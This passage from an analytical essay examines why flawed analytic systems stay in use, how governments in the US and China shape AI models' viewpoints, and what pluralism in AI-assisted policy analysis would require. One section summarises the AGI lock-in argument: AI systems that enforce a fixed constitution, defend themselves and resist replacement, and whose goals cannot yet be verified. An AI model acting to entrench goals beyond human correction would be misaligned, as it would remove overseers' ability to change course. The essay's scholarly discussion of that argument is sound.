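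Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained their model on tested patients, so it could have had the same fault as the heart-trace models. They therefore checked what happened to untested patients, and many of those the model had ranked as high-risk went on to have heart attacks or die. They also found that high-risk patients were less likely to die if they happened to arrive during hospital shifts that tested more people. The model suggested where the doctors were going wrong, but the proof came from deaths and staffing patterns, which were not determined by the model or by the doctors' choice of whom to test.

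A single system can also be easier to examine than many separate offices. Hedden and Raghavan point out that monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect, because the results follow directly from one algorithm's ranking. In the fraud example, an analyst could swap the starting records, giving North 10 cases and South 12, and run the model again. Within minutes, the analyst would see it send every inspector to South, showing that the ministry's whole programme depended on a difference of two cases. If experienced inspectors had chosen North because of the same two cases, nobody could have repeated their experience with the numbers reversed to check. But the test needs access to the model, which a supplier may refuse, and it can't show how much fraud there is in South, which the ministry could learn only by sending someone there.

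## Why a known error may stay in place

Suppose the analyst convinces everyone at the ministry that the model has been sending every inspector to North because of a difference of two fraud cases. The model may still assign next month's inspections, because regional offices have built their paperwork around its scores, a rule requires those scores, or the minister likes the results.

### Systems that are expensive to leave

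Replacing a system costs money now and brings its benefits later. Suppose a flood map's known faults waste £2 million a year, and a replacement would cost £15 million, mostly for converting old records and rewriting the software that reads them. The change would save a net £5 million over ten years but lose £9 million over a three-year budget like that of England's flood programme, so an official could sensibly leave the replacement to her successor. If other departments meanwhile connect their own software to the map, the cost of replacing it might rise to £25 million, more than the £20 million it would save over ten years.

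Britain's state-owned Post Office has struggled for years to replace Horizon, an accounting system from the Japanese company Fujitsu that a court found faulty. Horizon showed money missing from branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on its figures. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon's bugs could create false shortfalls and had done so. The Post Office decided to build a replacement, but by 2024 the expected cost had risen from £180 million to £1.1 billion, and it later turned to buying existing software instead. More than five years after the ruling, branches were still using Horizon, though the judge had found its latest version far more robust than earlier ones. A replacement had to handle everything from parcels to bank deposits in more than 11,000 branches, and Horizon had to keep running until one was ready.

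Categories can be as hard to replace as software. American hospitals record each diagnosis with a code from an international classification of diseases. The World Health Organization endorsed the tenth edition in 1990, but American hospitals and insurers used a version of the ninth for billing until October 2015. The US health department knew that the old codes were too coarse and that some parts of the list were running out of room. The new version had about 68,000 diagnosis codes, compared with about 14,000 in the old one. But the codes determined what insurers paid, so thousands of organisations had to switch on the same day. The department first scheduled the switch for 2013, then postponed it by a year, and Congress forced a further delay. The department estimated that a one-year delay would cost between $1 billion and $6.6 billion, partly because organisations that were ready would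 have to keep both systems running.

General-purpose AI models may be easier to replace, because they read ordinary text, so a ministry can send the same documents to a different model. In early 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude and phase it out, after a dispute with the Defense Department over restrictions on its use. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reported that the General Services Administration (GSA) also ended its purchasing agreement with the company. A government can therefore order agencies to change models for reasons unrelated to the quality of the analysis. The things around the model, such as the records it reads and the forms its output fills, are harder to change.

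### Rules that name a source

Credit ratings show how the law can keep people using an analysis they distrust. A rating agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds rated speculative in the agencies' manuals. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, let brokers hold less capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) against bonds rated highly by agencies it recognised, and many similar rules followed.

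In the 2000s, banks bundled home loans into securities, and the credit rating agencies gave AAA ratings to large parts of the bundles. Their models underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell across the country. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006. The agencies also had a commercial reason to be generous, since the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings.

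A bank that doubted the ratings still had a reason to act on them. Under American rules from 2001, a bank typically needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million to hold the same amount of AAA mortgage securities. The requirement would have been the same even if the bank's own analysts thought the securities were just as risky as the loans.

Congress tried to end federal rules' reliance on credit ratings in 2010. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act gave agencies a year to review their rules for references to ratings and told them to substitute other standards of creditworthiness, but the work took much longer. In 2012, banking regulators redefined "investment grade" to depend on whether the borrower had adequate capacity to repay, and required banks to do some analysis of their own. They rewrote the capital rules in 2013. In June 2023, the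 SEC removed ratings from one of its last rules that still referred to them, which covers trading during share and bond offerings.

Moody's, S&P and Fitch kept their position and still issue about 95% of outstanding ratings in the United States. The Act did not cover private contracts or state insurance regulators. Many investment funds promise their clients that they will hold only bonds above a certain grade, and the state regulators still rely on ratings for most bonds, although they commissioned separate models for mortgage securities after the crisis. When the Federal Reserve set up a programme to buy companies' debt in 2020, it used the agencies' ratings to decide which companies qualified. In the capital rules for foreign governments' debt, regulators replaced the ratings with risk classifications from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, so banks moved from one shared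 source to another.

The law removed many requirements to use credit ratings, so a bank with good analysts could disagree with the ratings. But a small bank without such analysts still needed an outside opinion, and the three agencies had one for almost every bond.

People may also follow a source that no rule requires, because following it is safer for them. Suppose an official believes that the national flood map is wrong about one street. If she follows the map and the street floods, her colleagues will blame her a little, since everyone used the map. If she overrules it and turns out to be wrong, they will blame her five times as much. Let p be the probability that she is right. Overruling the map exposes her to less expected blame only if

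5(1 − p) < p

which means that p must be above 5/6, or about 83%. An official who is 70% sure that the map is wrong will still follow it if she wants to protect herself. A hundred officials could all privately think so, and the map would stay in use.

Courts can add to this pressure. They often judge professionals partly by what others in the profession accept, so a doctor who departs from a widely used system may have more to explain than one who follows it. In the Horizon prosecutions, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The people accused of theft rarely had such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records.

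### Governments that set the viewpoint

The officials in these examples might have welcomed a correction if it had been easy and safe. But the person who controls a system may prefer its current viewpoint and have the power to keep it. A developer can change how a model treats a subject by retraining it, rewriting its instructions or filtering its answers. Ball and Hackemann argue in *Position* that the methods developers use to prevent harmful output can equally be used for censorship. A former insider in the British government's AI work told Dunn of a struggle over models between their engineers, their owners and politicians.

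In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. According to the Federal Register, agencies may buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, includes admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models must not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

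The stated reason for Executive Order 14319 is accuracy. George Mason University's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, Executive Order 14319* (2025) quotes the order's warning that built-in ideological biases can distort what models produce. The order's best-known example was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order applies to what the government buys, and Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that it also says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

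Critics reply that the order imposes an ideology of its own. The order names DEI as a dogma and gives no example from the political right. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) describes it as an attempt to force AI companies to conform to the administration's agenda, and Brookings asked what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice. The criticism applies mainly to the second principle. A ministry that wants to avoid lock-in could adopt the first almost unchanged, because users have a reason to look further when a model's output acknowledges conflicting evidence.

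In December 2025 the White House budget office gave the order force by telling agencies to put its principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that resellers may also have to disclose the instructions and filters they add to another company's model. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. In October 2026 the Defense Department issued softer standard contract language, which gives suppliers 15 business days to respond to a complaint about an answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

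The GSA drafted its own clause in March 2026. By August, companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were objecting to parts of a revised version (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of its text and asked suppliers only for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still demand documents about the principles and test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Whoever runs the tests will decide what counts as such content, and a lawyer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the phrase could mean very different things to different people.

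China's government is more open about requiring a viewpoint. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the state or undermines national unity. They also forbid discrimination and false information. Their stated aims are to encourage the technology's healthy development and protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights.

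A 2024 technical standard turned these duties into tests. At least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of questions had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it was supposed to answer. The second set included questions about China's political system and history, so a developer couldn't pass by training the model to avoid politics. Large platforms whose algorithms could influence public opinion must also file details in a national registry and update them when the systems change (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*).

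Critics see the rules as an extension of censorship, which already affects models before anyone tests them. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained one version of language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese-language encyclopedia, and another on Chinese Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two versions associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and events in Chinese history.

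The Chinese measures also became milder between draft and final version. The draft of April 2023 said that generated content should be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final text calls for effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempts organisations that use AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese ministry's internal analysis tool could therefore fall outside the measures, although its developers may have started from a model trained to pass the tests. The American order, by contrast, applies to the government's own tools, not the public's. It is a more direct route to a single viewpoint in official analysis, but it is also easier to reverse, because the next president could revoke it on taking office.

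### Whether AI misleads autocrats

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI makes autocrats more likely to be deceived by the analysis they control. All governments need to learn whether their policies work. Democracies learn this, imperfectly, from elections, opposition parties and the press. Autocrats suppress these sources, so they have to rely on informants, petitions, secret polls and official statistics. Machine learning seems to offer them a safer substitute, because it can infer what people want from their behaviour without letting them organise.

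Farrell and colleagues think the substitute will fail because the ruler's ideology affects what the system measures, the goals it is given and how officials interpret the results. Officials also falsify the data when their careers depend on it. During Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved people into city apartments to improve the figures, and those people later became poor again. Democracies also use biased algorithms, but people harmed by them can protest with some chance of success.

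The essay does not test its argument, and Farrell, who co-wrote the essay, called its claims plausible rather than proven in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). He pointed to better evidence from the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang took ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. He then examined how well AI could learn to do the same. The AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). People who expect punishment avoid saying what they think, so the AI has few examples of their views to learn from. Adding more Weibo posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China does not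 censor, improved accuracy significantly.

This supports the essay's claim about data, though the study tested how well AI finds posts to censor, not how well a ruler understands the country. It also suggests a remedy for the ruler. Yang argued in a later article, summarised on Journal of Democracy's *Eddie Yang* page, that autocracies have the advantage because they can take data from democracies, while democracies take in data that repression has distorted.

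Others expect AI to give autocrats better information. The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that central control of information, which handicapped dictatorships in the twentieth century, might become their decisive advantage. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that China has already eased the conflict between censorship and gathering information, by keeping the internet useful for monitoring people while preventing them from using it to gain freedom.

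Pollution monitoring in China suggests when the optimists are right. Local officials used to be able to alter the readings from their cities' monitoring stations. Research led by the economist Michael Greenstone found that when the government automated the stations, reported levels of one kind of dust and soot immediately rose by 35%. The central government learned more because the new instruments bypassed the officials who had a reason to lie. Political opinions are harder to measure this way, because people can change what they say once they know someone is listening.

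Anastasopoulos and Lian calculate that if a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime, and is right 99% of the time, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. They conclude that no amount of computing power can remove this problem, but the calculation depends on the error rate. A system that wrongly flagged one person in a million would produce only one false alarm. Their stronger argument is that people adapt, for example by using code words or leaving their phones at home, so a model trained on last year's behaviour becomes less accurate. They accept that AI is good at recognising people the state already suspects.

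China's reversal on Covid shows that even an autocracy can abandon a dominant view of a problem. For nearly three years officials judged their success mainly by the number of infections, and colour codes in an app determined who could travel. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned some bank depositors' codes red to stop them protesting about their frozen savings. Nationwide protests against the controls followed in November, when the economy was also under strain, and on 7 December the government lifted most of the rules. The information that ended the policy came from the protesters, some of whom the government then detained.

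### Whether advanced AI could preserve an institution's aims

All these causes of persistence can weaken, because contracts expire, laws change and rulers die. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do essentially all the intellectual work that people do, might remove some of these limits. They claim that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values or goals exactly, and to build institutions that pursue them competently for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

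Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a dominant government might write a constitution and train an AGI to understand and enforce it. The government would make every military and police robot obey the constitution, and would store copies of the AGI in several places. As the working systems learned and changed, officials or other AIs would reload the original AGI and ask it whether the current ones still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon James Madison and ask him what he had meant.

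The part about storing copies is the easiest to believe. Suppose five sites each have a 1% chance of losing their copy in a given year, and the others replace any lost copy. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five in one year is one in ten billion, and the chance that this happens within a million years is about one in 10,000. But one war could destroy all five sites, and a fault in the original would be in every copy.

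The whole argument needs five premises:

1. AI becomes able to do an institution's work, including enforcing its rules.
2. Developers can give AI a chosen goal and check that it keeps it.
3. Exact copies of the goal survive.
4. The institution can defeat or outlast anyone who wants to replace it.
5. Someone with enough power wants to set it up.

Finnveden and colleagues focus on what is technically possible. Their longest estimates assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create the institution and let it defend itself. MacAskill argues that something like this is also fairly likely. He expects AI to arrive this century and speed up technical progress so much that one country or alliance could become far stronger than the rest. People with power have usually tried to keep it, and he sees no reason for them to stop once they have the means.

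The second premise is currently the least secure. Developers can't yet read a model's goals from its inner workings, and MacAskill's proposal for treaties enforced by AI depends on future advances that would make this possible. Without such advances, an institution might preserve a slightly wrong version of its goals, or wrongly believe it had preserved them.

Competition is a serious reason to doubt the fourth premise. A state that acted on false beliefs would waste money and lose wars, so its rivals could overtake it. MacAskill replies that competition would end if one power came to dominate the world, or weaken if defence became much easier than attack. Competition is also a better check on false beliefs than on unusual aims. A government with a bad flood map loses towns, but one that cares only about rich districts can have an excellent map and still neglect the Terraces forever. The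 long-term danger is therefore mainly that an institution's aims will stay fixed, even if it keeps correcting its factual beliefs.

Succession has ended many regimes, since new leaders want different things from old ones. MacAskill thinks technology could change this too. Rulers might live much longer or leave power to AI systems that imitate them, and they could choose the values of the digital beings who come next. He also argues that short periods of control could add up, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on.

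Whether this works depends on how the risk changes at each stage. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting through ten of them, or about 10,000 years, is only 35%, and it falls towards zero as more stages follow. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the chance of lasting indefinitely is about 81%. To last indefinitely, the rulers therefore need both a high chance of surviving each stage and a risk of failure that falls much faster than the number of stages grows. MacAskill gives reasons to expect this but no way to measure it.

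Outside shocks such as epidemics, droughts and new inventions have also disrupted many governments. MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict and manage almost all environmental dangers, and expects disruption from new technology to stop once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover. Both expectations are speculative. If an AI consults an original copy of itself, that copy will have no information about later events. The copy's keepers would have to explain those events to it, and their explanation could influence its answer.

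MacAskill estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-run future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI taking over. He presents the figure as a personal judgement. As a historical example, he says the American Constitution has carried some of its framers' values through more than two centuries. But Congress and the states have amended it 27 times, and it might not have lasted if they couldn't change it.

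### Whether a new model brings a new viewpoint

Companies replace today's AI models every year or so, so lock-in to any one model is unlikely. An error can still survive the replacement, because the data, categories and objective in a viewpoint often come from outside the model. If the flood ministry buys a new model and gives it the old map, the Terraces will be left out just as before. A better model might do the same calculation faster and describe the result more persuasively.

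The companies can also reuse their tests from one generation of models to the next. A developer that trains each new model to meet the same standard, whether a benchmark, a neutrality clause or a set of questions about Chinese history, will tend to reproduce what the standard rewards. The institutions described in *AGI and Lock-in* would do this deliberately, by approving a new system only if the original system agreed.

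Switching to a model from another country may not provide fully independent sources. For example, an official who switched from a Chinese model to an American one to avoid Chinese state media might not avoid it entirely. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers writing in *Nature* traced Chinese state-influenced text in AI training data and warned that models can present government-manipulated content as if it were objective. The evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models, and such text would mostly affect questions about China.

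Some omissions do disappear when the model is replaced, as happened when nuclear power returned to answers about the climate. An agency that had to give up Claude could rerun some old cases on the replacement, with the same documents and instructions, to find out which parts of its analysis had depended on Claude. If an option appeared for the first time, Claude had probably been leaving it out. If the option was still missing, the agency could change the documents and run the cases again.

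## What pluralism means and what it costs

Whether an agency that replaces Claude with another company's model gains a second viewpoint depends on which parts of an analysis need to differ. Five things can be plural:

- suppliers, the companies that provide the analysis
- models, the systems that produce it
- answers, the forecasts or recommendations that reach the decision-maker
- values, the aims that determine which option ranks first
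- categories, the terms in which someone poses the problem

### Three suppliers or three analyses

Suppose two ministries must each choose between the wall and the Terraces. One buys AI models from three companies, gives them all the same flood map and asks each to score the schemes by avoided damage. The other buys from one company but runs three analyses. The first uses the usual map and formula, the second uses a flood model that predicts a quarter less river damage, and the third counts protected homes instead of money.

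| What could be plural | Three suppliers, one method | One supplier, three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Three | One |
| Models | Three AI models, one flood model | One AI model, two flood models |
| Answers | Wall, wall, wall | Wall, Terraces, Terraces |
| Values | Money | Money and households |
| Categories | Flooded homes | Flooded homes |

A ministry that uses models from three suppliers is safer if one company fails, raises its prices or slants its model. It will also catch more mistakes. If each model independently makes an arithmetic error in 5% of cases, at least two of the three will make one in the same case only 0.7% of the time. But if all three models use the same map and it leaves out 300 houses, they will all leave out those houses.

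The ministry with three methods is better protected against lock-in to one viewpoint because it learns that its choice depends on the forecast and on what it wants to maximise. But its supplier could change all three analyses at once, and its officials had to decide which assumptions to vary. Neither ministry would notice a flood that spared every home but closed the only road to a hospital.

Counting different answers is not enough to show how many values are in use. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how closely AI models followed an organisation's own way of making decisions. In one field, models with very different scores were about equally accurate. Two such models could agree on today's cases but disagree when the organisation's values called for an unusual answer.

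### Several answers from one model

Some researchers want a single model to represent many views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways to do this:

- Overton pluralism: the model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
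- Steerable pluralism: the model answers from whatever perspective the user chooses, such as a tenant's or an insurer's.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of residents want a wall and 30% want ponds, it recommends ponds three times in ten.

A model with distributional pluralism is useful for predicting survey results, but a minister who asks it a question once may get only one view. Steerable pluralism helps her only if someone thinks to ask for the missing perspective. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism, so a steerable model could still show each official only what she already believes.

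Overton pluralism comes closest to what the minister needs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to give several perspectives. But someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and a model can list five reasonable answers without examining whether the question was good.

Sorensen and colleagues also found signs that ordinary post-training reduces distributional pluralism. They compared models' answers with people's answers to international surveys, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions match. For Google's Gemma, the distance from American answers was 0.36 before post-training and 0.52 after. The distance grew for nearly all the models they tested, though every model dates from 2024 or earlier.

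When people's values conflict, a ministry may still need one decision. Sorensen and colleagues suggest modelling each member of a "jury" separately, then combining their ratings with an explicit formula. If n people give an option ratings of u₁, u₂ and so on, one family of formulas is

score = ((u₁^(1−a) + u₂^(1−a) + … + uₙ^(1−a)) ÷ n)^(1/(1−a))

The number a measures aversion to inequality. When a is 0, the score is the ordinary average. As a grows, the score approaches the lowest rating. (When a is exactly 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of their ratings multiplied together.)

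Suppose two streets rate a wall at 9 and 1, and a mixed scheme at 4 and 4. When a is 0, the wall wins by 5 to 4. When a is 1, the mixed scheme wins by 4 to 3, and at 0.5 they tie. The ministry has consulted both streets and recorded their ratings correctly, but the choice still depends on whoever sets a. Sorensen and colleagues also acknowledge that some philosophers deny that people can trade all values against each other on one scale, which would mean that no setting of a is right.

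### Who chooses the categories

Collecting more preferences doesn't help if the survey has no place for what people want to say. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) calls this problem "ontological flattening". It occurs when a system turns a disputed idea, such as safety or belonging, into a fixed category that the people affected can't easily challenge.

One of Mushkani's examples is a project to make an image generator produce more inclusive designs for public spaces. Thirty community organisations took part over two years. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including comfort and accessibility. People then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the researchers used majority votes to train the model. Participants preferred the new model's images more often than the old one's, but they often rated a pair as equal.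 Such a rating might mean that the images were equally good, that each was better in a different way, or that people could not answer the question from a picture. Training only on which image won each comparison discards these distinctions.

In another project, a model used photographs to rate how inclusive streets were. Participants had linked inclusiveness to acceptance and belonging, but the model could shift its meaning towards how attractive a street looked. A flood ministry could make a similar mistake if it asked 10,000 residents only how much damage a flood would do to their homes. It would get a precise average but might never learn about the hospital road.

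Mushkani separates outcome pluralism, which concerns the variety of a system's answers, from procedural pluralism, which gives people authority over its categories, evidence and revision. A ministry can still use categories, since every analysis has to simplify, but Mushkani objects to simplifications that hide disagreement and leave people no way to challenge them. The argument explains how a well-meant consultation can miss something, but there is little evidence for the proposed audit. The cases come from Mushkani's own related projects, and nobody has yet shown that the audit improves decisions.

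### Plural opportunities and plural technology

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) considers pluralism from the perspective of people subject to algorithmic decisions. It borrows the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that controls access to opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and few people can get around it. Algorithmic pluralism exists when no set of algorithms forms a severe bottleneck.

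Jain and colleagues consider variety in algorithms' components, criteria, processes and owners, but value it only if it gives different kinds of people real chances. Ten employers with different names that all reject the same applicants would fail this test. Jain and colleagues also imagine a rich society where a single algorithm could pass, because it gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year, so nobody is shut out for long.

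This definition suits hiring better than policy. An algorithm that chose at random between equally promising applicants could spread opportunities more widely. If a ministry chose at random between the wall and the Terraces, the benefits would not always go to the same people, but the ministry would still learn nothing about the groundwater missing from its map.

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) calls for pluralism in the technology itself. It criticises leading AI companies for trying to build autonomous systems that outperform people. It argues that this concentrates money and decisions in a small technical elite, and that the elite's worldview will displace local expertise and other values as those systems spread. The paper proposes "digital plurality", in which many technologies build on one another, complement people's abilities and help people set goals together.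 Its examples include Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy.

"How AI Fails Us" predates ChatGPT, and general-purpose models have since become useful for far more tasks, which weakens its claim that the leading AI companies' approach is unproductive. The concern about who sets the goals doesn't depend on that claim. The paper deliberately describes no fixed end state, so it is hard to say whether a particular ministry has achieved the digital plurality it proposes.

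### Whether diversity improves judgement

When five independent advisers vote, they can do better than any one of them because their mistakes partly cancel. Hong and Page (2004) describe a different benefit in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*: people who search differently can find options that others miss. In their model, each person starts from some option and moves to better ones until they can't find an improvement. A group gets stuck only at an option that none of its members can improve.

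Suppose four flood plans are worth 40, 60, 80 and 100 points. An engineer and a planner improve them as follows.

| Starting plan | Engineer stops at | Planner stops at | Both together stop at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Average** | **85** | **80** | **100** |

The engineer is better than the planner on average. But a second engineer who thought identically would add nothing, so two engineers would still average 85.

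Hong and Page's theorem assumes that nobody makes a plan worse, nobody always finds the best plan, someone can improve any plan that isn't the best, and one kind of problem-solver is the best on average. They prove that a random group will then outperform an equally large group of the best individuals, if both the groups and the pool of candidates are big enough. This is because the best individuals in a huge pool are all copies of the same problem-solver, while a large random group contains every kind.

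In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that this makes the theorem useless for choosing real people. If there are six kinds of problem-solver, one for each face of a die, 50 throws will almost certainly include all six. In 10,000 throws, the best kind will almost certainly appear at least 50 times, so the "best 50" will be 50 copies of one problem-solver. Employers can't hire clones, and two real engineers would know different things. Thompson also found that the theorem can fail if two options have the same value, and she considered the corrected version trivial.

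In Hong and Page's simulation, problem-solvers searched 2,000 random values between 0 and 100 for the highest. Each used a different set of step sizes, so none were clones. Over 50 trials, groups of ten chosen at random averaged 94.5, while groups of the ten best averaged 92.6. With groups of 20, the gap fell to about one point. In one typical run, the best individual scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so choosing at random sacrificed very little ability. A ministry's potential advisers probably differ much more in ability.

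When Thompson repeated the simulation, groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than the typical random group. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, explained the original result. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends diversity as the explanation and argues that researchers need a clearer measure of it. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms but finds her point about randomisation valuable. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) offers a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the simulations and concludes that they can't reliably show when diversity beats ability.

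A more modest conclusion still holds. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson reads Hong and Page as showing that the best individuals need not make the best team. A ministry could therefore gain from a second analysis that is less accurate overall, if it finds options the first one misses. But everyone in Hong and Page's model agrees on what each plan is worth, so it can't show whether people with different values would decide well together. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* studies a version of that question and finds that, under certain conditions, scientists with different standards reach more satisfying results than scientists who share one.

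### How much the viewpoints should communicate

People who work on a problem separately can converge on one approach once they compare results. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two methods. Each scientist used whichever method looked better so far, and saw only the results of colleagues they were linked to. Communities where everyone saw everyone's results settled on a method faster, but were more likely to settle on the worse one.

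A simplified example shows why. Suppose ten councils each build ponds at ten sites. Everyone knows that walls protect half of such sites. Ponds protect 55%, but nobody knows this yet. A council will stop building ponds if fewer than half of those it hears about work. If all the councils share their results, there is a 13% chance that bad luck makes all ten give up on ponds after the first round. No council then builds another pond, so none of them finds out that ponds work better than walls.

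Now suppose the councils form a ring, and each one hears only from its two neighbours. With less evidence, each council has a 23% chance of giving up, but the chance that all ten give up is under 5%. Any council that continues will produce new results, which may change its neighbours' minds. Councils in a ring make more mistakes at first, but they have a smaller risk of making a permanent one.

Zollman later used the history of stomach ulcers as an example. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. If fewer researchers had relied on the 1954 study, someone might have corrected its error sooner.

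*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that restricting communication between researchers helps mainly when the problem is hard, because there are few researchers, little data or only a small difference between the methods. When the evidence is plentiful and clear, sharing everything is faster and about as reliable. A ministry with ambiguous results from one pilot scheme therefore has more reason to keep its analysts apart than a ministry with thousands of consistent gauge readings.

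### What pluralism costs

When decision-makers judge cases separately, similar people receive different treatment. Suppose two benefits offices each decide 90% of claims correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 18% of claims. If they shared one system, they would never disagree, but both would still be wrong on 10% of claims. Disagreement between employers gives a rejected job applicant a second chance, but whether someone receives a payment they are legally entitled to should not depend on which office handles the claim. A ministry can reduce this conflict by consulting several analyses when it writes the rule, then applying that rule to everybody and allowing appeals.

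Extra analysis also takes money and time. Suppose the better of two schemes is worth £10 million more than the other, and a second study would cost £1 million. The study is worth buying only if it has more than a 10% chance of correcting a wrong choice. If the delay would also cause £1 million in flood damage, the chance must be more than 20%. A second study may easily pass this test for a flood defence that will last 50 years, but rarely for an order to evacuate a town tonight. Mushkani warns that consultation can also exhaust communities and rely on their unpaid work, and therefore treats payment and translation as requirements.

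Using several analyses can also make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. If a forecast fails, each supplier can blame another's data, and the minister can say that she followed expert advice. She can also pick whichever analysis supports what she already wanted to do. Suppose a scheme is a waste of money, but each analysis has an independent 20% chance of supporting it. With three analyses, the chance that at least one supports it is 49%. Officials can limit both problems by deciding how to weigh the analyses before seeing the results, and by naming one person who must explain the decision.

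Finally, giving several answers can create false balance where the evidence is settled. A model that presented the link between smoking and lung cancer as one view among several would mislead people. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest stating how much support each answer has. But they count an answer as reasonable if a large part of the population would accept it, even if the evidence for it is poor. They allow developers to add restrictions, and a ministry would need some. It could require evidence for factual claims while leaving disagreements about aims open. For example, it could require gauge readings to support any claim about whether the Terraces flood in heavy rain, but allow different answers on whether the Terraces should get the money before the riverside houses.

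### A working standard

These costs are easier to justify if each additional viewpoint is independent, competent, heard by decision-makers before they decide, and able to change their decision.

Two analyses are independent if a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other for the same reason. The ministry with three suppliers fails this test for errors in its map, although it may pass it for arithmetic mistakes. The ministry with three methods does better on the forecast, but a fault in its only AI model could affect all three analyses.

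Competence matters because adding advisers who are usually wrong makes a majority vote less likely to be right. Advisers should be judged on their competence on the point in dispute rather than their general ability. A council engineer who knows little about national flood risk may be the best judge of the drains under one street.

A review that arrives after the ministry has signed the contract can help only with the next scheme. The same is true of a consultation that begins after officials have fixed the categories and options, and Mushkani regards such consultation as token participation.

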